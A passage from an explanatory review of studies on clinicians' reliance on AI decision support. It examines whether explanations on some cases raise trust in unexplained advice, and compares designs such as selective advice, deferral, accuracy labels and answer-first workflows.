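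*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports poor results for inexperienced clinicians. Twenty-one clinicians assessed two children with an AI tool and two without it. When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. The percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so a few different answers would change these rates considerably. The tool underlined the behaviour behind each suggestion, so clinicians never saw unexplained advice.

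Most of these experiments used written cases or images with no real patient at risk, and doctors may behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a computer classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying of AI text, but it does not show how physicians respond when the AI makes a wrong recommendation.

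### Clinicians who saw both kinds of advice

Clinicians often report that explanations increase their trust. Four of seven medical imaging studies in the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* linked explanations with greater trust. In one of these, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. A stronger test is to give the same clinicians advice with and without explanations and compare their ratings.

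*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 23 health professionals decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, helped by a tool that gave each patient a severity score. The first five cases came with the score alone, and the next five added charts showing which features had raised or lowered it. Although 91% of participants considered explanations of individual recommendations important, the charts did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding.

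The order of the cases rules out a test of spillover, because participants judged the unexplained cases before seeing any explanations. The melanoma study also showed clinicians unexplained advice before explained advice, as did an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with AI predictions, then with predictions and highlighted images. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with highlighted images added, but the last increase was not significant.

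Showing clinicians unexplained advice first suits researchers who want to know what explanations add. A study of spillover would need to show some clinicians the explained cases first. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) describes a small study that varied the order. Sixteen clinicians each judged ten cases, five with a prediction alone and five with an explanation as well. The researchers randomised which set came first so that one would not influence the other.

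The influence the researchers wanted to avoid is spillover, and their data could be used to look for it. On the unexplained cases, clinicians who saw that set first correspond to group A, and those who saw it second to group B. But the 16 clinicians made only 80 unexplained decisions in total. The researchers also kept only cases that the model got right, so even a large sample of this kind could not show whether spillover makes doctors follow wrong advice.

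### Hiding the advice itself

A more recent experiment tested what happens when clinicians see only some of a system's predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to decide on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, so the AI made three separate predictions per patient.

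Every clinician first assessed three patients without AI. For the next six patients, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while a second group saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. The researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a hidden prediction did not mean the AI had ruled out the condition.

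| Decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to do harm | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI's predictions were hidden (last column), clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without the AI (first column), and the increase was statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

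The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the instructions. But this should also have reduced unnecessary treatment, which did not fall. A rough calculation from the rates in the table puts d′ at 0.75 without AI and 0.43 with hidden predictions, which suggests that clinicians became worse at telling which patients needed treatment, as well as less willing to treat. The researchers also suggest that the predictions that remained visible may have drawn attention to some conditions and away from others, which fits these results better.

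The experiment is closer to group B than most clinical studies are, because clinicians saw a system that was only partly open to them. However, the experiment hid advice rather than reasons, so it cannot show whether explanations increase reliance on unexplained advice. It does show that what a system displays for one condition can change decisions about another. People in the number games seemed to infer too little from missing information, while these clinicians may have inferred something from it even after confirming that they should not. The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or case order could explain part of the change.

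The increase in untreated conditions was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. If experience explains the difference, a short spillover trial with new users could give a poor estimate of the effect in a hospital that has used such tools for years.

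## When added reliance helps, and designs that limit the harm

Relying more on a tool is a mistake only if the tool is less accurate than one's own judgement. Whether trust spillover harms patients therefore depends on whether the doctor or the tool is more often right when they disagree about an unexplained case.

Let p be the share of these disagreements in which the tool is right, and q the share in which the doctor is right. On a yes-or-no question they add up to 1. With more possible answers both can be wrong, so they may add up to less. Suppose spillover makes the doctor switch to the tool's answer in an extra share s of disagreements, equally often for right and wrong advice. She gains sp and loses sq, so her accuracy in disagreements changes by

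s(p − q).

In a hypothetical example, doctors use a tool to diagnose breathless patients who might have a clot, pneumonia or heart failure. When a newly qualified doctor disagrees with the tool, the tool is right 50% of the time, she is right 30% of the time, and both are wrong 20% of the time. If s is 10%, spillover raises her accuracy in these cases by 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.02, or two more right answers per 100 disagreements. When a lung specialist disagrees with the same tool, it is right 35% of the time and he is right 55% of the time, so the same spillover gives him two fewer right answers per 100 disagreements.

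The formula is simpler when it covers all unexplained cases, including those where the doctor and tool agree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the disagreements. If the tool is right on a share a of all unexplained cases and the unaided doctor on a share u, spillover changes her overall accuracy by s(a − u), which is a gain if the tool is more accurate than she is on those cases and a loss if it is less accurate.

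Added reliance often has a small effect on accuracy. In the data behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people's first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If people had switched to the AI's answer ten percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point.

A hospital can't work out p from the tool's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) teamed 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. When humans and AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to chance as a guide to who was right. To estimate p, doctors would need to record their own answers on a sample of unexplained cases before seeing the tool's.

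### When the extra switching is unequal

Spillover may not affect right and wrong advice equally. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures for disagreements. Relative AI-reliance covers cases where the AI is right and the user is initially wrong, and relative self-reliance covers cases where the user is initially right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the tool is right in a share p of disagreements and the doctor is right in the remaining share q. If spillover raises her rate of switching to the tool's answer by x when the tool is right and by y when she is right, her accuracy in those cases changes by px − qy. If the tool is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the doctor in the other 40, spillover lowers her accuracy only when y is more than 1.5 times x.

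The overall rate of reliance does not show which kind of switching occurred. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and is followed equally often. Its users can be right every time if they reject only its mistakes, but only 33.3% of the time if they reject only correct advice.

An explanation can make switching more selective on the case it explains, as it did for Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, but it does not always do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. A doctor looking at unexplained advice is given no reasoning that she can check, so the natural starting assumption is that her willingness to follow it increases equally whether the advice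 is right or wrong.

But the same increase in willingness to switch can raise the acceptance of right and wrong advice by different amounts. Suppose a doctor already switches to the tool's answer in 85% of disagreements where the tool is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. If spillover lowers her threshold c by 0.25, these rates rise to about 90% and 50%. The first rises less because she already accepted most of the right advice. If the tool is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, her accuracy on them falls by 0.9 points (0.6 × 5.1 − 0.4 × 9.9 = −0.9). Spillover can therefore lower the accuracy of a doctor who already uses the tool well, even if the tool is right more often than she is.

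### Labelling advice that comes without reasons

Designers who expect harm can try to make users' reliance depend more on each individual case, using the counter-explanations, separate voices and probability displays described earlier. None of the studies cited here tested such a design in a system that explains only some of its decisions, so applying their results to one is extrapolation. The studies of withheld advice come closest, because their users got help with some items and not others.

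The easiest change would be to add a label above the clot tool's unexplained advice, such as "No reasons available. Advice of this kind is right 75% of the time." This would discourage the doctor from judging that advice by the explained cases, and give her a figure to compare with her own record.

People do not use stated accuracy figures well. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 students in their first puzzle experiment that the AI was about 76% accurate, but the students got only 49.8% right after seeing its answers. If the figure held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by copying every answer. They relied partly on their own confidence. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, a stated accuracy led to more false alarms.

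An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses, included a survey question on whether the average person could outperform an AI that was right 80% of the time. A doctor would have to compare the AI's accuracy with her own, and few doctors know how accurate they are on hard cases.

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead, because it covers agreements as well as disagreements. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the tool is right in only 56% of their disagreements. A label of 75% would make a close call look much clearer than it is. A better label would give the tool's accuracy in past disagreements.

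A label may also lead doctors to reject good advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. A general warning about unexplained advice could have the same drawback, since it does not help doctors tell which advice is wrong.

### Asking for the doctor's own answer first

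In a two-step workflow, the doctor commits to an answer before she sees the tool's. This should help her form an independent view and notice when she disagrees with the tool. Buçinca and colleagues counted the workflow among their cognitive forcing designs, which reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite two other favourable studies. In one, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, the workflow improved people's performance when working with an AI.

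Their own comparison found the opposite. Of the 298 people who finished, 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately and 146 answered first. Everyone judged the same 15 university students, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, which would raise a 40% acceptance rate to 51%. It also took an average of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8, roughly ten seconds more per student.

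Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could catch the AI's mistake by looking at a photograph of the meal, so it helped to think briefly for themselves. Nobody can confirm from a table of grades that a student will drop out. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked hard on a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. A difficult clot case is probably more like the student task, although a result based on four wrong predictions could depend heavily on those particular students.

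The workflow also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who answered before seeing the prediction, those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). Among people who saw the prediction immediately, those who saw explanations reported slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). The missing spillover experiment would have to use the answer-first workflow to calculate switch rates, so it might find spillover that would not occur in a hospital where the advice appears immediately.

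Spillner and colleagues propose asking the doctor for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low, but have not tested this. In a confidence-gated tool, the low-confidence cases would be the unexplained ones. Routine patients would take no extra time, and the request would alert the doctor to a hard case. The 2026 result is still a reason to test the idea before adopting it, because a doctor's first answer is least secure in hard cases.

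### Leaving out part of an explanation

People may barely read an explanation that supports what they already think. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. All of them had already given the answer the AI suggested, and the researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. But participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases.

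A partial explanation leaves some of the reasoning to the user. The clot tool might list a normal heart rate and no leg swelling, then leave the doctor to check for recent surgery, so she has to think about the patient to complete the argument. De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025 in two experiments with 264 and 210 people.

Each missing step makes the explanation harder to check. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, if checking takes too much work, a hurried doctor may go back to accepting the advice unread.

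A designer could instead give the analysis and withhold the recommendation. *Beyond Recommender* included an "Analyzer" of this kind, which reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI performed poorly. When the AI performed well, people rejected more of its correct answers with the Analyzer than with a plain recommendation. This design is therefore better suited to a tool that is weak on hard cases.

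Partial explanations in every case would remove the contrast between explained and unexplained advice. A confidence-gated tool could provide them, but a hybrid could not, because its black box cannot produce exact reasons.

### Giving advice only when it should help

A designer can try to raise p in s(p − q), instead of lowering s, by showing advice only where it is likely to be more accurate than the user's own answer. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to predict how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Most participants made a first prediction and then, depending on their group, saw an algorithm's prediction always, sometimes or never. For one group, the algorithm's prediction appeared only when a model trained on earlier participants' predictions estimated that it was likely to be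 closer to the truth than the person's own.

The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. "Adopted" is how often people switched to the algorithm's exact prediction when it differed from their own.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Adopted | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
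| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The model showed the advice for 37% of predictions and chose correctly whether to show it 74% of the time. People did better with this selected advice than with constant advice, but they did worse when the advice was chosen at random, so the benefit came from the selection.

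People also followed advice more when they got less of it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Even among people shown advice at random, those who saw it less often followed it more (a correlation of −0.23). Like spillover, this effect increases reliance for reasons unrelated to the case being decided. The added reliance helped here because the model tended to show advice when the advice was better than the person's own prediction.

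The drawback of selected advice is that it led to more misses, as the last column shows. People wrongly classed 51.4% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. About 326 in 1,000 defendants in the experiment's data broke their terms, so per 1,000 defendants, selection avoided about 102 false alarms and added about 31 misses. Selection is therefore better only if a miss is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For blood clots, a miss can be fatal and a false alarm usually means an unnecessary scan, so selection with the same effects would probably do more harm than good.

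Later methods tailor the choice to the individual. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) selectively offers readable rules, taking into account the person's past decisions and tolerance for being contradicted. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also estimates how likely the person is to accept a recommendation, since rejected advice is of no use. But that estimate may become outdated once the system starts withholding advice, because withholding can change how people respond.

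A preregistered experiment shows this happening. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI that explained its recommendations. One group saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle, while the other got advice every time. Both groups received advice in the same way on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

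| Acceptance on the last two decisions | Constant advice | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between their response and that of the self-rated experts was significant. Among the experts, the gap between those who sometimes got no advice and those who always got it appeared only after the AI had withheld advice. On decisions they had first got wrong, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, among experts who sometimes got no advice, but fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among those who always got it. Withholding some advice therefore seems mainly to have stopped confident people from losing interest.

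Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing advice. The self-rated experts reported about 20% less of this effort when the AI withheld some advice, but the researchers estimate that the reduction accounts for only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possible cause is that where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for an equally good alternative, which could have seemed pointless to someone who had already chosen well. The researchers checked whether these disagreements explained the decline and found no sign that they did.

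This design is close to the missing spillover experiment. It randomly assigned people to different kinds of system, and the groups responded differently to items presented in the same way. But the AI withheld its advice rather than its reasons. All the advice it gave was also correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the confident people would have accepted more wrong advice too. The change depended on how skilled people thought they were rather than how accurate they were, so it did not favour those who most needed help.

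### Leaving hard cases to the doctor

The simplest way to keep trust in explained advice from causing over-reliance on unexplained advice is to give no unexplained advice. The tool gives advice only when it can explain it, and leaves the other patients to the clinician.

Deferral also discards advice that might have helped. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 70% of hard cases, and her errors are independent of the tool's. The table uses the invented switch rates from the beginning. Without spillover, these are 50% for right advice and 30% for wrong advice, and they rise to 60% and 40% with spillover.

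| Tool's accuracy on hard cases | Deferral | Unexplained advice, no spillover | Unexplained advice, with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 76% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 65% |

With the better tool, deferral loses six points and prevents a spillover that was slightly more helpful than harmful. With the worse tool, deferral is the best option even without spillover. In both rows, whether the advice is shown matters more than spillover does.

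These figures assume that a doctor who gets no advice decides as she would have without the tool. Jabbour and colleagues' second experiment casts doubt on this, because clinicians left more conditions untreated when the AI deferred to them than when they had no AI, and they rated these patients as slightly more difficult. Because the researchers knew the true diagnoses, their system deferred more accurately than a real one could. Even so, physicians recovered only about 2 of the 10 points of accuracy they lost when they saw the wrong predictions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 13 of 18. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation study in which deferral did reduce the harm from a faulty AI, but that AI hid either all of its output or none. A tool that gives one diagnosis per patient is more like the conservation task.

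A more drastic version also lets the AI decide the easy cases alone. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect from answers people had already given to their visual puzzles, so nobody used such a system. If the AI had decided whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and people had decided the rest, accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. Such a system would also remove the source of spillover, because users would no longer read explanations for easy cases. In medicine, no doctor would review those patients.

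### The duty to give reasons

If explanations on easy cases cause harmful reliance on hard ones, a hospital could hide all explanations, turning group B into group A. But explanations have purposes besides accuracy. A patient about to take blood thinners for months can fairly ask why, and a doctor who has to defend a decision needs more than "the tool recommended it". *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* notes that explanations are also meant to make AI trustworthy to the people its decisions affect. On this view, a hospital should not hide explanations from patients merely because doctors on average decide better without seeing them.

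One reply is that the hospital can record the tool's reasons without showing them when the doctor decides. An auditor could then look for faulty patterns, and a patient could get an explanation afterwards, much as Article 86 of the AI Act provides for some uses. This serves accountability better than it serves the patient, who needs reasons before deciding whether to accept a treatment. The doctor can often give her own reasons, which may be better than the tool's, but she can't do so if she followed the tool because she had no clear view herself.

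A record is also only as good as the reasons in it. The reasons a language model gives may be incomplete, and a record for the black-box part of a hybrid system may contain only an approximation of its reasons.

Delaying the explanations may not prevent spillover either. If the doctor reads forty sensible reasons at the end of her shift, it's too late for them to affect her decisions about those patients, but she may still trust the tool more the next morning. To avoid that, someone else would have to do the audit, or her review would also have to cover the tool's results on unexplained cases.

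Putting the reasons behind a button may be a better compromise. The doctor could open them when a patient asks or when the advice surprises her. The hospital would also have a better case for the US exemption, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of the advice. Many doctors would probably not click the button, just as most of Kim and colleagues' participants did not click the links to sources. That would limit spillover, but the reasons would then rarely help anyone catch a mistake.
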